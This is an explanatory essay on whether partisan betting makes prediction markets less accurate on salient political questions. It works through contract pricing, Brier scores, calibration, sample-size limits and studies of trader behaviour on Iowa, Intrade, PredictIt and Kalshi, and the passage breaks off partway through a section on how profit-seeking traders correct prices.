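# Do prediction markets become less accurate on high-salience partisan questions?

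## How market prices are read as forecasts, and why partisan betting might spoil them

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as an election, an inflation figure or a football match. The standard contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Journalists, academics and traders commonly read its price as a probability, so they take a price of 62 cents on a candidate's contract to mean that the candidate has a 62% chance of winning.

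Those headlines have become more common. *The Wisdom of the Crowds* (Lux and Sapozhnikov, 2026) puts trading volume at nearly $64 billion in 2025 and on pace for $325 billion in 2026. CNN has made the exchange Kalshi its official prediction-markets partner, and Dow Jones planned to run prices from Kalshi's rival Polymarket across the Wall Street Journal, Barron's and MarketWatch, according to Fortune (2026). *Gambling on Democracy* (ACDC, 2026) counted contracts on 460 of the 470 congressional seats up for election in 2026; two years earlier, Kalshi covered 9% of races and Polymarket 16%.

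Many people who bet on a presidential election want one side to win, and a common worry is that their bets make prices less accurate on the divisive questions the public watches most. If they buy their own side's contract at any price, and traders looking for a profit do not sell them enough of it, the price moves away from the true probability. Judging this worry requires knowing how a price forms and what "less accurate" would mean.

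### How a one-dollar contract trades

Kalshi's *Who are you trading with?* explains that traders on the exchange always trade with another member, not with Kalshi. One member, the maker, posts an offer stating a side (Yes or No), a price and a quantity. The other, the taker, accepts the best available offer. The order book is the list of offers not yet accepted.

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) give a real example in *Makers or Takers*. On 7 May 2025, Kalshi members were trading a contract that would pay $1 if US consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April. A Yes contract cost 32 cents and a No contract cost 72 cents, which add up to $1.04 because the offers came from different makers. Each trade creates a Yes and a No that together pay $1, so the two buyers must put in $1 between them. Yes was available at 32 cents because someone was bidding 68 cents for No, and No was available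 at 72 cents because someone else was bidding 28 cents for Yes. The bid–ask spread is the 4-cent gap between the 28-cent bid for Yes and the 32 cents it cost to buy.

A newcomer to this market could buy Yes immediately at 32 cents or No at 72. She could also post a bid for either one. A bid of 30 cents for Yes would appear to other traders as an offer of No at 70 cents, and a bid of 69 cents for No would appear as an offer of Yes at 31. By bidding, she would get a better price if someone accepted, but she would risk finding no taker.

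The quantities on offer matter as much as the prices. Only $33.60 worth of Yes was on offer at 32 cents, with another $3,336 at 33 cents. Someone spending $5,000 on Yes would have bought all of both and paid more than 33 cents for the rest. A large purchase raises the price in this way, and the price stays up unless new sellers arrive.

Some makers do this for a living. A maker who bids 28 cents for Yes and 68 cents for No, and finds takers for both, has paid 96 cents for a pair that must pay $1. Kalshi's *Makers and takers* describes this as a sure profit. From March 2024, Kalshi's *Initial Market Maker Program Terms and Conditions* required participants to quote prices in designated contracts at specified hours. Makers can revise or cancel their quotes when news arrives. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) contrasts this with an older design, in which a formula set the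 price and only a trade could move it.

Fees slightly weaken the incentive to correct mispricings, because traders can't profit from correcting one smaller than the fee. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged only takers, at 7 cents × P × (1 − P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars. That is 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract before rounding. Kalshi has since begun charging makers too.

### From a price to a probability

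The case for reading a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance starts from expected value. A trader who thinks the event has a 70% chance values a Yes contract at 70 cents, and so expects to earn 8 cents by buying it at 62. A trader who thinks the chance is 55% values a No contract at 45 cents, and expects to earn 7 cents by buying it at 38. Buying Yes pushes the Yes price up and buying No pushes it down, until the money on the two sides balances.

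That argument makes the price a sort of compromise between traders' beliefs, but the price can be far from their average belief. Bürgi and colleagues recount a model by the economist Charles Manski that shows this. Suppose traders have equal wealth, do not mind risk, and put everything they have on the side they think is underpriced. At a price of 62 cents, the market balances only if 62% of traders buy Yes and 38% buy No. We then know only that the Yes buyers think the chance is above 62% and the No buyers think it is below. The average belief could be as low as 38% (Yes buyers barely above 62%, No buyers at zero) or as high as 86% (Yes buyers certain, No buyers barely below 62%). Other theorists showed that the price equals the average belief if traders are cautious in a particular way, which economists call log utility, and if their beliefs are spread symmetrically.

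Theory does not settle whether prices can be read as probabilities, so the usual test is how often past contracts paid out. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, uses the example of the evening of the 2024 US presidential election, when contracts traded near 62 cents. Reading that price as a 62% chance is accurate if contracts at that price pay out about 62% of the time. A small practical problem is that Kalshi's site displays the last traded price as a percentage, which can differ from the current price. The inflation contract showed 28% when a buyer of Yes had to pay 32 cents.

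The political scientist Christopher Wlezien told Undark (2026) that a market is a "forecasting device" and a poll is a "preference-registering device". The worry about partisan betting is that, on some questions, market prices partly reflect what bettors want to happen rather than what they expect.

Most of the evidence on political market prices comes from six exchanges. Many of the details here come from *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026), which studies who trades on such exchanges and how.

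- The Iowa Electronic Markets, which the University of Iowa has run since 1988 for teaching and research, charge no fees and let each trader invest at most $500.
- Intrade was the largest prediction market at the time of the 2012 US election, according to Free Systems' *Inside the Markets Aggregating Political Reality*.
- PredictIt, a small research-oriented US exchange, long held each trader to $850 per contract. A cap of this kind is a position limit.
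- Betfair is a British betting exchange, where customers bet against one another and not against a bookmaker.
- Polymarket is an offshore exchange that runs on a blockchain and admits traders under pseudonyms. Its contract on the 2024 presidential winner drew about $3.6 billion.
- Kalshi received a US federal licence in 2020, without limits on stakes, and first listed election contracts in October 2024. Its presidential contract drew more than $250 million in a month.

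### Three ways for a price to be inaccurate

People who call a market inaccurate may mean any of three things.

The first is that its prices were far from the actual outcomes. The Brier score measures this by averaging the squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

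Another complaint is that prices are poorly calibrated, meaning they don't match how often events happen. Contracts priced at 70 cents should pay out 70% of the time. One form of miscalibration is when prices are too close to 50 cents, with likely events priced too low and unlikely ones too high.

Directional bias is a systematic tilt toward one party, team or side. It is the complaint closest to the worry about partisans.

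The table below uses invented data to show how much these can differ. Each imaginary exchange lists 20 contracts, one for each district, on Party A winning there.

| Exchange | Prices of the 20 contracts | Results | Favourites that won | Brier score | Gap between price and frequency | Tilt toward Party A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | ten at 98¢, ten at 2¢ | A wins the first ten only | 20 of 20 | 0.0004 | 2 points | none |
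| South | ten at 80¢, ten at 20¢ | A wins the first ten only | 20 of 20 | 0.04 | 20 points | none |
| East | all at 50¢ | A wins ten | no favourites | 0.25 | none | none |
| West | all at 60¢ | A wins ten | 10 of 20 | 0.26 | 10 points | 10 points |

South is badly calibrated because its 80-cent contracts always paid out and its 20-cent contracts never did. Its Brier score is still far better than East's, even though East is perfectly calibrated, because South's contests were easy to predict and East's were 50-50. If an event's true probability is q and the price is p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is the difficulty of the question, which no forecaster can remove, and the second is the forecaster's error.

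Under the same formula, West's ten-point tilt toward one party makes its score only 0.01 worse than East's, because squaring shrinks small errors. A three-point tilt would worsen the score by less than 0.001. A partisan bias large enough to mislead readers can therefore barely change a Brier score.

The two measures also diverge on real exchanges. Le computed both for six subject areas on Kalshi. Political contracts had the worst calibration, with an average gap between price and frequency of 11.7 percentage points, but the best Brier score, 0.119. Sports contracts had an average gap of only 0.8 points but a worse Brier score, 0.185. Political contracts scored better despite their poor calibration because their prices did more to separate the contracts that paid from those that did not, a quality forecasters call resolution. Whether political markets are less accurate than sports markets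 therefore depends on the measure.

Crane and Strumpf found that in the last month of the 2024 campaign, Kalshi's Brier score was 0.041 across all 56 state and district presidential contests but 0.182 in the seven battleground states. Most of the other contests were near-certainties, and including easy contests makes any forecaster look more accurate.

Counting correct favourites is an even worse measure, because it ignores the size of the price. North and South both get full marks in the table. Bürgi and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the Kalshi prices in their sample were below 10 cents or above 90, where picking the favourite takes little skill. Clinton and Huang, in *Prediction Markets?*, examined more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign and counted how often each exchange's prices favoured the correct outcome: 93% on PredictIt, 78% on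 Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. But Kalshi and especially Polymarket list many unusual questions, such as whether a candidate will say a particular word in a speech. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), when Clinton and Huang controlled for question type, those two exchanges no longer differed significantly, though PredictIt remained ahead.

Poor calibration also has causes that involve no partisanship. Bettors have long tended to overpay for unlikely outcomes and underpay for likely ones, which is known as the favourite–longshot bias. Bürgi and colleagues found that people who bought Kalshi contracts for under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money, across many categories of question. Bartlett (2026) analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* and found that people buy too much Yes in markets that mostly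 settle No. Le accordingly estimates the two effects separately, with compression as the slope and yes/no tilt as the intercept of one regression.

Timing can also distort a comparison between famous and obscure questions, so the prices have to be taken the same length of time before each result. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) studied 23 million trades on Kalshi sports contracts and found that prices were almost perfectly calibrated in the middle of a contract's life and much worse calibrated near its end.

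### How many outcomes it takes to see a bias

Suppose a market prices one party at 53 cents in close races when its true chance is 50%. How many races would it take to detect this three-point tilt?

The party's observed winning rate over n independent races will differ from 50% by luck alone, with a standard error of about 0.5/√n. By convention, a gap counts as detected when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a three-point tilt, setting 1.96 × 0.5/√n equal to 0.03 gives n ≈ 1,067 races. Detecting a five-point tilt takes about 384 races, and a ten-point tilt about 96. With these sample sizes, the chance of detecting a real tilt is only one in two. Raising it to 80% for a three-point tilt takes about 2,200 races. Fewer races are needed for lopsided contests, about 200 for a three-point error on a 95% favourite, because their results vary less.

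The United States has held 60 presidential elections. Even if a modern exchange had priced all of them and all had been close, the standard error would be 6.5 percentage points.

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, found similar numbers for forecasters in general. A forecaster who calls 75% of presidential elections correctly needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of doing better than someone tossing a coin. A forecaster with 55% accuracy needs 559 elections.

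State and district races look like a way out, but their results move together. If the polls understate one party in Wisconsin they probably do so in Michigan. Grimmer and colleagues give the variance of a measured accuracy rate as

σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

where T is the number of elections, N the number of races in each, σ² the variance of a single result and ρ the correlation between forecasting errors in the same election. Adding races shrinks the first term and leaves the second alone. With a correlation of 0.2, chosen here for illustration, 50 state results from one election carry the information of about 4.6 independent ones, and 460 congressional results carry that of about 5. The same algebra governs an average tilt in prices.

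Treating each trade as a separate outcome makes the problem worse. Crane and Strumpf counted 367,615 purchases on Kalshi's two main presidential contracts in 2024 and computed a calibration score that would lie 40 standard deviations from zero if the purchases were independent. They warn against that reading because all the purchases settled on the same election. Le found that standard errors became about 50 times larger after accounting for trades that share an event.

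A single result is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a market is. Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* uses the example of 2024, when Polymarket gave Donald Trump about a 60% chance and Metaculus, a forecasting site where no money changes hands, gave him about 50%. Trump's victory was 1.2 times as likely under Polymarket's forecast as under Metaculus's, so a reader who had been 90% sure that Metaculus was closer to the truth should afterwards be 88% sure. Brier scores for that race add no further evidence, because with a single outcome they mostly rank forecasters by the probability they gave the winner. A single miss is weak evidence too. Fortune lists among the markets' recent errors the roughly 75% chance that Kalshi and Polymarket gave the reality-TV personality Spencer Pratt in June 2026, but a well-calibrated market gets a quarter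 of its 75% forecasts wrong.

Researchers can work around the shortage by pooling thousands of contests of different kinds. They can also compare prices with each other, since two equivalent contracts at 50 and 56 cents cannot both be right, whoever wins. Where an exchange shares its records, they can look at what the traders did.

### The argument that partisan money spoils prices

*Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* (Johnson, February 2024) gives the fullest statement of this worry. Johnson argues that politics is a matter of identity for millions of people, as a football club is for its fans, and that many of them bet to show loyalty. Their "dumb money" goes into the best-known national contests. Hedge funds and billionaires would exploit similar pricing errors in the stock market, but they mostly stay out of political betting. State-level contracts draw perhaps a tenth of the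 attention, so shrewder bettors dominate them and the prices are better. Johnson cites a sportsbook that in 2020 made Trump a slight favourite nationally but Joe Biden the favourite in every swing state.

During the 2024 campaign, some people argued more simply that the markets leaned toward Trump because their users were young men who liked cryptocurrency. Crane and Strumpf point out that an unrepresentative crowd distorts a price only if its members trade according to their politics, and only in proportion to the money behind those trades.

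Suppose a candidate's true chance of winning is 50%, but committed supporters trade as though it were 70% and committed opponents as though it were 30%, while everyone else trades at the true 50%. Crane and Strumpf use a benchmark in which the price is the average belief weighted by dollars. If the two camps bring equal sums, their errors cancel and the price is 50 cents. If supporters bring 30% of the money and opponents 10%, the price is 54 cents. If neutral traders then add enough money to reduce those shares to 7.5% and 2.5%, the price falls to 51 cents. The benchmark is crude because it takes the amount of neutral money as given, whereas a price of 54 cents itself gives profit-seeking traders a reason to bring more.

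High salience, meaning wide attention and many new or occasional bettors, could therefore make a market more or less accurate. The attention brings in partisans, but it also brings the trading volume that makes correcting them worthwhile. The worry is justified only if partisan money grows faster than the money correcting it. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion, each of which could be refuted.

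1. Salient partisan questions attract people who bet for their own side. Trading records would count against this if party allegiance did not predict which contract people buy, or if it predicted their choices just as well on obscure questions as on famous ones.
2. The money these people bring is lopsided. Evidence that the two camps stake similar sums would count against this, and so would prices that erred toward the side with less partisan money.
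3. Profit-seeking traders do not fully offset it. It would count against this if prices fell back soon after a one-sided surge that no news explained, if equivalent contracts kept the same price on different exchanges, or if a standing policy of betting against the crowd's favourite side earned nothing after fees.
4. Prices on such questions are therefore less accurate than on comparable quiet ones. Famous questions that matched or beat quiet ones on Brier score and calibration, and showed no tilt toward the side with more partisan money, would refute this. "Comparable" means equally close contests, on the same exchange, at the same distance from the result.

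Prediction markets could be less accurate on partisan questions even if partisan betting were not the cause. Fees, position limits and the cost of tying up money for a year can all distort political prices, and the favourite–longshot bias compresses prices toward 50% whichever party is ahead. A poor record on politics is therefore not enough to show that partisans distorted the prices. An average error near zero would not rule this out either, because lopsided money may favour one party in one election and the other party in the next, so the errors could cancel over many elections even if every price was wrong. Clearer tests identify the side with more partisan money before the result is known, then check whether its contract was overpriced.

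## Do people bet on the side they support?

Many people bet on the side they support, especially those who bet small sums a few times. But the argument's first two premises also require that partisans bet enough money to matter and that most of that money be on one side. To test this, researchers need records that link each trade to a person whose politics they know or can estimate. The University of Iowa kept such records in 1988, and Kalshi shared some from 2024.

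### Four motives that look alike

Suppose a candidate's contract costs 40 cents and her true chance of winning is 40%. Three people buy it.

Anna supports the candidate and wishfully believes the chance of a win is 55%. She thinks the contract is a bargain at 40 cents and would stop buying if the price passed 55 cents. Ben also supports the candidate. He doubts that she will win but enjoys betting on her to express his support, so the price hardly matters to him. Carl does not care who wins. He likes cheap contracts with a large payout, and would have bought the opponent's contract if it had been the one priced at 40 cents. His taste is one possible source of the favourite–longshot bias. In *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias*, Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) ask whether love of risk or misjudged probabilities explains that bias among racing bettors.

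Dora also supports the candidate but gives the candidate only a 30% chance of winning, so she would expect to profit by buying the opponent at 60 cents. She is unwilling to bet against her own side, so she stays out of the market, and the records don't show her motive. Had she traded, she would have pushed the candidate's price down.

Surveys suggest that many people expect the candidate they support to win. Forsythe, Rietz and Ross (1999), in *Wishes, expectations and actions*, collect American polls that asked people both how they would vote and who would win. In 1980, 87% of Jimmy Carter's voters expected Carter to win and 80% of Ronald Reagan's voters expected Reagan to win. In the lopsided race of 1984, only 29% of Walter Mondale's voters expected him to win. Wishes seem to sway people most when the outcome is in doubt, so wishful thinking should affect markets most in close elections.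 But people lose no money by answering a survey wrongly, and they may be more careful when they bet.

### Supporters in the Iowa market

Traders in a 1988 Iowa market were not careful enough to keep their political preferences out of their bets. In that market, 192 members of the University of Iowa traded shares in the presidential candidates, with an average stake of about $25. A share in George Bush paid $2.50 times his fraction of the popular vote, so a price of $1.33 implied a forecast of 53.2%. The organisers surveyed the traders about their preferences and could match the answers to trades.

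Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues (1992), in *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market*, found that supporters of George Bush and Michael Dukakis tended to buy shares in their own candidate and sell shares in the other. On an average trading day, Bush supporters as a group bought a net 1.1 Bush shares and sold a net 2.3 Dukakis shares, while Dukakis supporters bought a net 2.0 Dukakis shares and sold a net 1.6 Bush shares. The two groups also judged the debates differently. After the third, 80% of Dukakis supporters thought he had done at least as well as Bush, compared with 22% of Bush supporters. Traders acted on these opinions. Those who thought Bush had won the first debate raised the Bush portion of their holdings by about 5 percentage points within two days, while those who thought Dukakis had won cut it by 4.

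The market's forecast was still very accurate. Counting only votes for the two main candidates, it had Bush ahead by 8.1 points on the eve of the election, and he won by 7.9. The final polls from six organisations gave him leads of 4 to 12 points.

To explain this, Forsythe and colleagues proposed the marginal-trader hypothesis, which says that the average trader may be biased, but the price depends on the few who keep posting offers close to it. Those traders can buy Dukakis shares cheaply from overconfident Bush supporters and sell them at a higher price to overconfident Dukakis supporters. The researchers identified 22 people who, on at least three days in the last three weeks, had an offer standing within two cents of the latest price or had another trader accept one of their offers. These traders had invested an average of $56, compared with $21 for the rest, and earned a median return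 of 9.6%, compared with zero for the rest. Their purchases showed no statistically significant tilt toward their own candidate.

The finding of no significant tilt among marginal traders is weaker than it sounds, because there were only 22 of them. In Dukakis shares, the daily gap between the two camps was 2.5 shares among marginal traders and 2.9 among everyone else. These gaps are nearly the same size, but there were so few marginal traders that chance could have produced theirs. In Bush shares, the marginal traders' gap was much smaller, 0.6 against 2.7. One man also met the definition of a marginal trader by selling all his Bush and Dukakis shares to buy nearly worthless shares in Jesse Jackson. He later said he wanted to "send a message to Jesse". The researchers reasonably left him out of the analysis, but his trades show that someone can post offers close to the price and still be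 expressing support.

The two camps' errors could also have cancelled each other. Forsythe and colleagues rejected this explanation because Bush supporters held only 49.7% of the market's value by election day, which they thought was too little to produce a forecast of a clear Bush win. But their reasoning only rules out a market that works like a poll of its own traders. If each camp instead started from roughly the right forecast and shifted it a few points toward its own candidate, an even split of money like the one they found would make the errors cancel.

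The difference between the two explanations matters for famous questions. If marginal traders keep the price accurate, it should stay accurate when a lot of money suddenly comes in from one side, but if it is accurate only because the two camps happen to be equal, that money will make it inaccurate.

Traders in later markets also favored the party they supported. Forsythe, Rietz and Ross report that in a 1993 market on Canada's parliamentary election, supporters of the left-wing New Democratic Party kept 17% of their holdings in its contracts, compared with 5% for traders as a whole. None of this proves that people bet on a party because they support it, since they may also come to support a party because they expect it to do well.

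A laboratory experiment can show whether wanting an outcome causes people to bet on it, because the experimenter chooses which outcome they want. Forsythe, Rietz and Ross had ten people trade certificates on a random draw that came up blue 30% of the time and green 70%. In some rounds, everyone would receive a $2 prize if a particular colour came up, however they had traded. The price of that colour rose in nine rounds out of ten, even though a cautious person should have bought the other colour as insurance against missing the prize.

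The effect on the implied probability was small, at less than two points even when every trader wished for the same colour. Prices in this laboratory were too high for both colours, so the fair comparison is blue's share of the two prices combined. That share was 34.0% with no prize, 35.7% when everyone wished for blue and 33.5% when everyone wished for green. The experiment was a single session with ten people and small prizes, and nobody's identity was at stake.

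### Refusing a free bet

In *Betting your favorite to win*, Morewedge, Tang and Larrick (2018) studied identity by offering people bets against presidential candidates and sports teams they supported. Such a bet is a kind of insurance, because it pays you if your side loses. The Journalist's Resource gives an example of the simplest version, in which a Boston Red Sox fan pays nothing and receives cash if the team loses.

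In two of their experiments, Morewedge and colleagues found that more than 45% of college-sports fans refused a free, real $5 bet against their own team, which nobody who cared only about money would turn down. Neither optimism nor a general dislike of insurance explained the refusals, since people readily accepted similar bets on outcomes unrelated to their loyalties. The researchers concluded that people avoid betting against their own side because it feels like evidence of disloyalty. More people accepted when the payment was larger. People may also overestimate how bad they will feel after betting against their side, as *Does It Pay to Bet on Your Favourite to Win* (2020) concluded from an experiment during the 2018 football World Cup.

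Whether Dora stays out of the market therefore depends on the price. Loyalty probably keeps her from betting against her candidate if the contract is overpriced by two cents, but if it is overpriced by twenty, she may decide she can live with the guilt. Such reluctance should let small pricing errors persist more easily than large ones.

Partisan betting should also produce many traders who only ever bet one way, and Intrade had plenty of them. *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) covers every transaction in Intrade's market on the 2012 presidential winner. Of the 5,906 accounts that traded Barack Obama's or Mitt Romney's contract, 87% never switched sides, and these supplied 32% of the volume. Accounts that strongly favoured one candidate supplied another 37%, accounts willing to take either side supplied 15%, and automated arbitrage between the two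 contracts supplied 16%.

Rothschild and Sethi suggest wishful thinking as a plausible cause, but they had no information about the traders' politics. Most of Intrade's traders made fewer than ten trades, and someone who trades once has no chance to switch sides. A trader with no party loyalty who always thinks Obama is underpriced will also buy only Obama contracts. Researchers need to know which side a trader supports to tell loyalty from opinion.

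### What Kalshi's traders did in 2024

Kalshi gave Crane and Strumpf anonymised records of its election trading from 4 October to 5 November 2024, covering $338 million of purchases. The records include each trader's home zip code but not their party, so Crane and Strumpf split each trader between the parties in proportion to the zip code's vote. Someone in an area that voted 80–20 for Donald Trump counts as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. With traders weighted this way, the "partisan gap" is the share of Republicans' money bet on Republican outcomes minus the share of Democrats' money bet on those outcomes.

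They also sorted traders by number of trades, on the theory that a single trade resembles a vote, while thousands suggest someone trading for profit.

| Trades made | Share of users | Share of all buying and selling | Money spent on the two main presidential contracts | Part of that money on Trump | Partisan gap, all election contracts | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | $3.4m | 27% | 6.8 points | −55.9% |
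| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | $34.4m | 56% | 6.9 points | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | $38.7m | 59% | 4.5 points | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | $33.0m | 68% | −0.2 points (with the row below) | −1.6% |
| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | $59.1m | 64% | −0.9 points | +1.5% |

People who traded once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. The partisan gap was about 7 points among casual traders and zero among those with more than 100 trades, who did 93% of the trading. Crane and Strumpf conclude that ordinary bettors bet on the side they support but that the people who set the price do not.

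The 93% figure is based on every purchase and sale, so a trader who buys and sells the same contracts all day adds to the total each time. But traders with more than 100 trades supplied only 55% of the money spent on the two main presidential contracts. Lighter traders supplied the other 45%, which is too much to ignore.

The 73% figure needs context. One-trade users supplied only 2% of that money, and the lighter traders as a whole put 56% of theirs on Trump. Loyalty also doesn't explain the Harris purchases well, because one-trade users in Republican areas favoured Democrats too. Harris's contract cost about 40 cents for most of the month, so Carl's preference for the cheaper side would produce the same pattern, as Crane and Strumpf acknowledge. Grouping users by number of trades may also have contributed. Someone who bought Trump and sold at a profit on election night made two trades and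 so moved into the next group, while someone left holding nearly worthless Harris contracts had little reason to trade again.

Most of the money on Kalshi came from Democratic-leaning places, which critics of the markets did not expect. Weighted by dollars, traders lived in places that voted only 28% Republican, yet about 60% of the money went to Republican outcomes. Men did 97% of the trading, and men in general voted for Trump by 55% to 43%, so the market should have leaned toward him if men bet on the side they supported. But among people with ten trades or fewer, men put a smaller share of their money on Republicans than women did.

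### Why seven points is an underestimate

The 7-point gap understates any difference between the parties, because the method infers people's party from their zip code and most areas are politically mixed.

Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal numbers of traders, one 60% Republican and the other 40%, with the rest Democrats. If Republicans everywhere put 75% of their money on Trump and Democrats put 25%, the true gap is 50 points. The first neighbourhood will put 55% of its money on Trump and the second 45%. Counting each trader as part Republican and part Democrat, in proportion to their neighbourhood's split, gives an estimated share on Trump of 51% for Republicans (0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 45) and 49% for Democrats, a measured gap of 2 points.

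Crane and Strumpf avoid much of this dilution by looking only at areas where one party won more than 75% of the vote. Among people who made two to ten trades, those in strongly Republican areas put 76% of their money on Republican outcomes and those in strongly Democratic areas put 39%, a gap of 37 points. Among people who made only one trade, the gap was 31 points. The headline number therefore greatly understates how partisan casual bettors are. Among people who made more than 100 trades, the gap was −2.5 points, so it stays near zero even with most of the dilution removed.

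PredictIt's 2016 market is a useful check because its records include party registration. Among 962 people who traded Trump against Hillary Clinton, Crane and Strumpf found that registered Democrats had 36% of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans had 58%. Crane and Strumpf call this 22-point gap several times larger than Kalshi's and attribute it to PredictIt's $850 limit, which stopped heavy traders from outweighing everyone else. But PredictIt's gap is between known partisans, while the Kalshi gap they compare it with is diluted. Among casual Kalshi traders in one-party areas, the gap was 31 to 37 points, which is larger than PredictIt's.

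The PredictIt figures have other limitations. Only 61 of the traders were registered Republicans, and the 719 traders with no major party on record had 59% of their shares on Trump, about the same as the Republicans. The figures also count shares rather than dollars, and Trump's shares were cheap. At his election-eve price of 22 cents, a Republican with 58% of her shares on Trump would have had only about 28% of her money on him.

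In the same data, people who had donated to Clinton's campaign bought proportionally more Trump shares than other traders did. Crane and Strumpf interpret this as insurance against a result the donors feared. If so, some committed supporters make the kind of hedge that Morewedge's sports fans refused.

### When partisan traders distort the price

In Crane and Strumpf's model, the distortion from an unrepresentative crowd is roughly three quantities multiplied together:

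distortion ≈ Q′ × ρ × Δ

Here Δ is the difference between the traders' politics and the voters' politics, with each trader weighted by the money they commit. ρ measures projection, the extent to which traders think the electorate is closer to their own politics than it is. Q′ converts an error about the vote into an error about the chance of winning. If either Δ or ρ is zero, the price is correct.

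Suppose a country is evenly divided and the Republican's true chance of winning is 50%. Every trader lives in a place that is either 20 points more Republican or 20 points less Republican than the country. If ρ is 0.05, each trader expects the national vote to be one point closer to the vote where they live than it really is (0.05 × 20). If each point of the vote is worth 10 points of winning probability, traders in Republican places think the Republican has a 60% chance, and traders in Democratic places think he has a 40% chance.

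- If all the money comes from Democratic places, Δ is −20 and the price is 40 cents.
- If the two camps bring equal money, Δ is zero and the price is 50 cents. It is correct, though every single trader is wrong by ten points.
- If Republican places bring 60% of the money, Δ is +4 and the price is 52 cents.

The example suggests that even a little projection can distort the price in a close race, where a small change in the vote changes the winner. With Kalshi's actual Δ of −21.6 points and the invented values above for the other two terms, Trump's price in the model would have been about 11 cents too low. Whether partisan traders distorted Kalshi's price therefore depends almost entirely on whether ρ was really zero among the traders with the most money.

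Crane and Strumpf do not observe ρ directly, because nobody asked the traders what vote they expected, so they infer it from the link between a neighbourhood's vote and its traders' purchases. For casual traders, a neighbourhood 10 points more Republican was associated with about 5 points more money on Republican outcomes. For traders with more than 100 trades, the figure was 0.8 points, with an uncertainty range of −0.3 to 2.4. That is clearly less than for casual traders, but it is consistent with some projection, which may be enough to matter in a close election.

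### How much the heavy traders' zero proves

Neighbourhoods are a poor guide to the politics of Kalshi's largest traders. A few hundred people, 0.2% of users, did 79% of the trading, and they may differ from their neighbours in politics as much as they do in trading habits. Judging traders by their area's vote also counts a Republican in Manhattan as mostly a Democrat. If the largest traders were mostly Trump supporters wherever they lived, and bet accordingly, they would put most of their money on Trump with no difference between Republican and Democratic areas, which is the pattern in Kalshi's records. Crane and Strumpf reply that on PredictIt, the vote in a trader's area closely matched the share of traders there who registered as Republicans. This supports using neighbourhoods to infer the politics of traders in general, but it does not cover Kalshi's largest ones.

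Only 441 of those heavy traders live in strongly Republican areas, compared with 2,417 in strongly Democratic ones. The gap of −2.5 points between the two groups has a margin of error of about 12 points in each direction.

The trading also took place within one month before one election, so the heavy traders' profits are weak evidence of their skill. The data came from Kalshi, which has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and other researchers would need the same access to check it. Kalshi's price moved closely with those on Polymarket, Betfair and the British bookmakers, so its heavy traders may only have kept it in line with prices set elsewhere. Nobody has examined the politics of the traders on those exchanges, and Crane and Strumpf say they cannot tell where the price originated.

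A more basic difficulty is that most of the heavy traders' money didn't reflect a view about who would win. About four-fifths of it came from traders Crane and Strumpf call two-sided, meaning that at least 10% of their money on the main contracts went to each side. Many of them were presumably market makers, who take both sides for a living, so it is unsurprising that the group's partisan gap was zero.

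The remaining fifth came from heavy traders who did pick a side, and their bets still reflected their politics. Their gap in one-party areas was 20 points, which is unlikely to arise by chance. One-sided traders with 11 to 100 trades had a gap of 33 points. Among people who take a position, experience or the prospect of profit seems to weaken partisan betting but does not eliminate it. The zero in the table comes mainly from the growing share of traders who stop taking positions.

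Crane and Strumpf answer that two-sided traders set the price and that they paid fair prices, since the prices implied they would win 51.4% of the time and they won 50.7%. But the two rates are almost certain to be close for anyone who buys both sides in similar amounts. Suppose a Yes contract worth 50 cents trades at 60. A market maker who buys one Yes at 60 cents and one No at 40 pays an average of 50 cents, and exactly one of the two pays out, so her purchases look fair even though the Yes price is ten cents too high.

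So the first premise holds for casual bettors, and to a lesser degree for heavy traders who pick a side. Crane and Strumpf did not compare the partisan gap across contracts, so their analysis of Kalshi's records does not show whether the premise holds more strongly on famous questions than on obscure ones. The second premise had less support in 2024, at least in the form critics gave it, because the money came from Democratic places and went mostly to Trump.

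The remaining traders are market makers, who have no reason to favour a party but can earn the spread as easily at a wrong price as at a right one. If supporters of one side keep buying, a market maker who wants to hold the price down has to sell to them and carry a growing bet on the other side until the election.

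## When profit-seeking traders correct a price, and what stops them

How far these traders hold the price down depends on how large a bet they are willing to carry. The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz modelled this in 2006 for traders with log utility, the form of caution that makes the price equal the average belief. A trader who has wealth W and gives the event a probability b will, at a price of p, buy

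W × (b − p) / (p × (1 − p))

A positive answer is the number of Yes contracts a trader buys, and a negative answer is the number of No contracts. Every Yes needs a matching No, so the purchases must sum to zero, which happens when the price p equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

Suppose profit-seeking traders have $80 million and correctly put a candidate's chance of winning at 50%, while partisans have $20 million and put it at 80%. If the price is the average of these estimates weighted by money, it is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 56 cents. If the election attracts more attention and only the partisan money triples, the price rises to about 63 cents. If both sums triple, it stays at 56 cents.

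The profit-seeking traders start with four times as much money as the partisans but still leave a six-point error because they stake so little of it. A No contract worth 50 cents costs 44, but a trader with log utility puts only 11% of her wealth into it because she has a 50% chance of losing her stake. Reducing the error to one point would take $1.74 billion of profit-seeking money against $60 million of partisan money.

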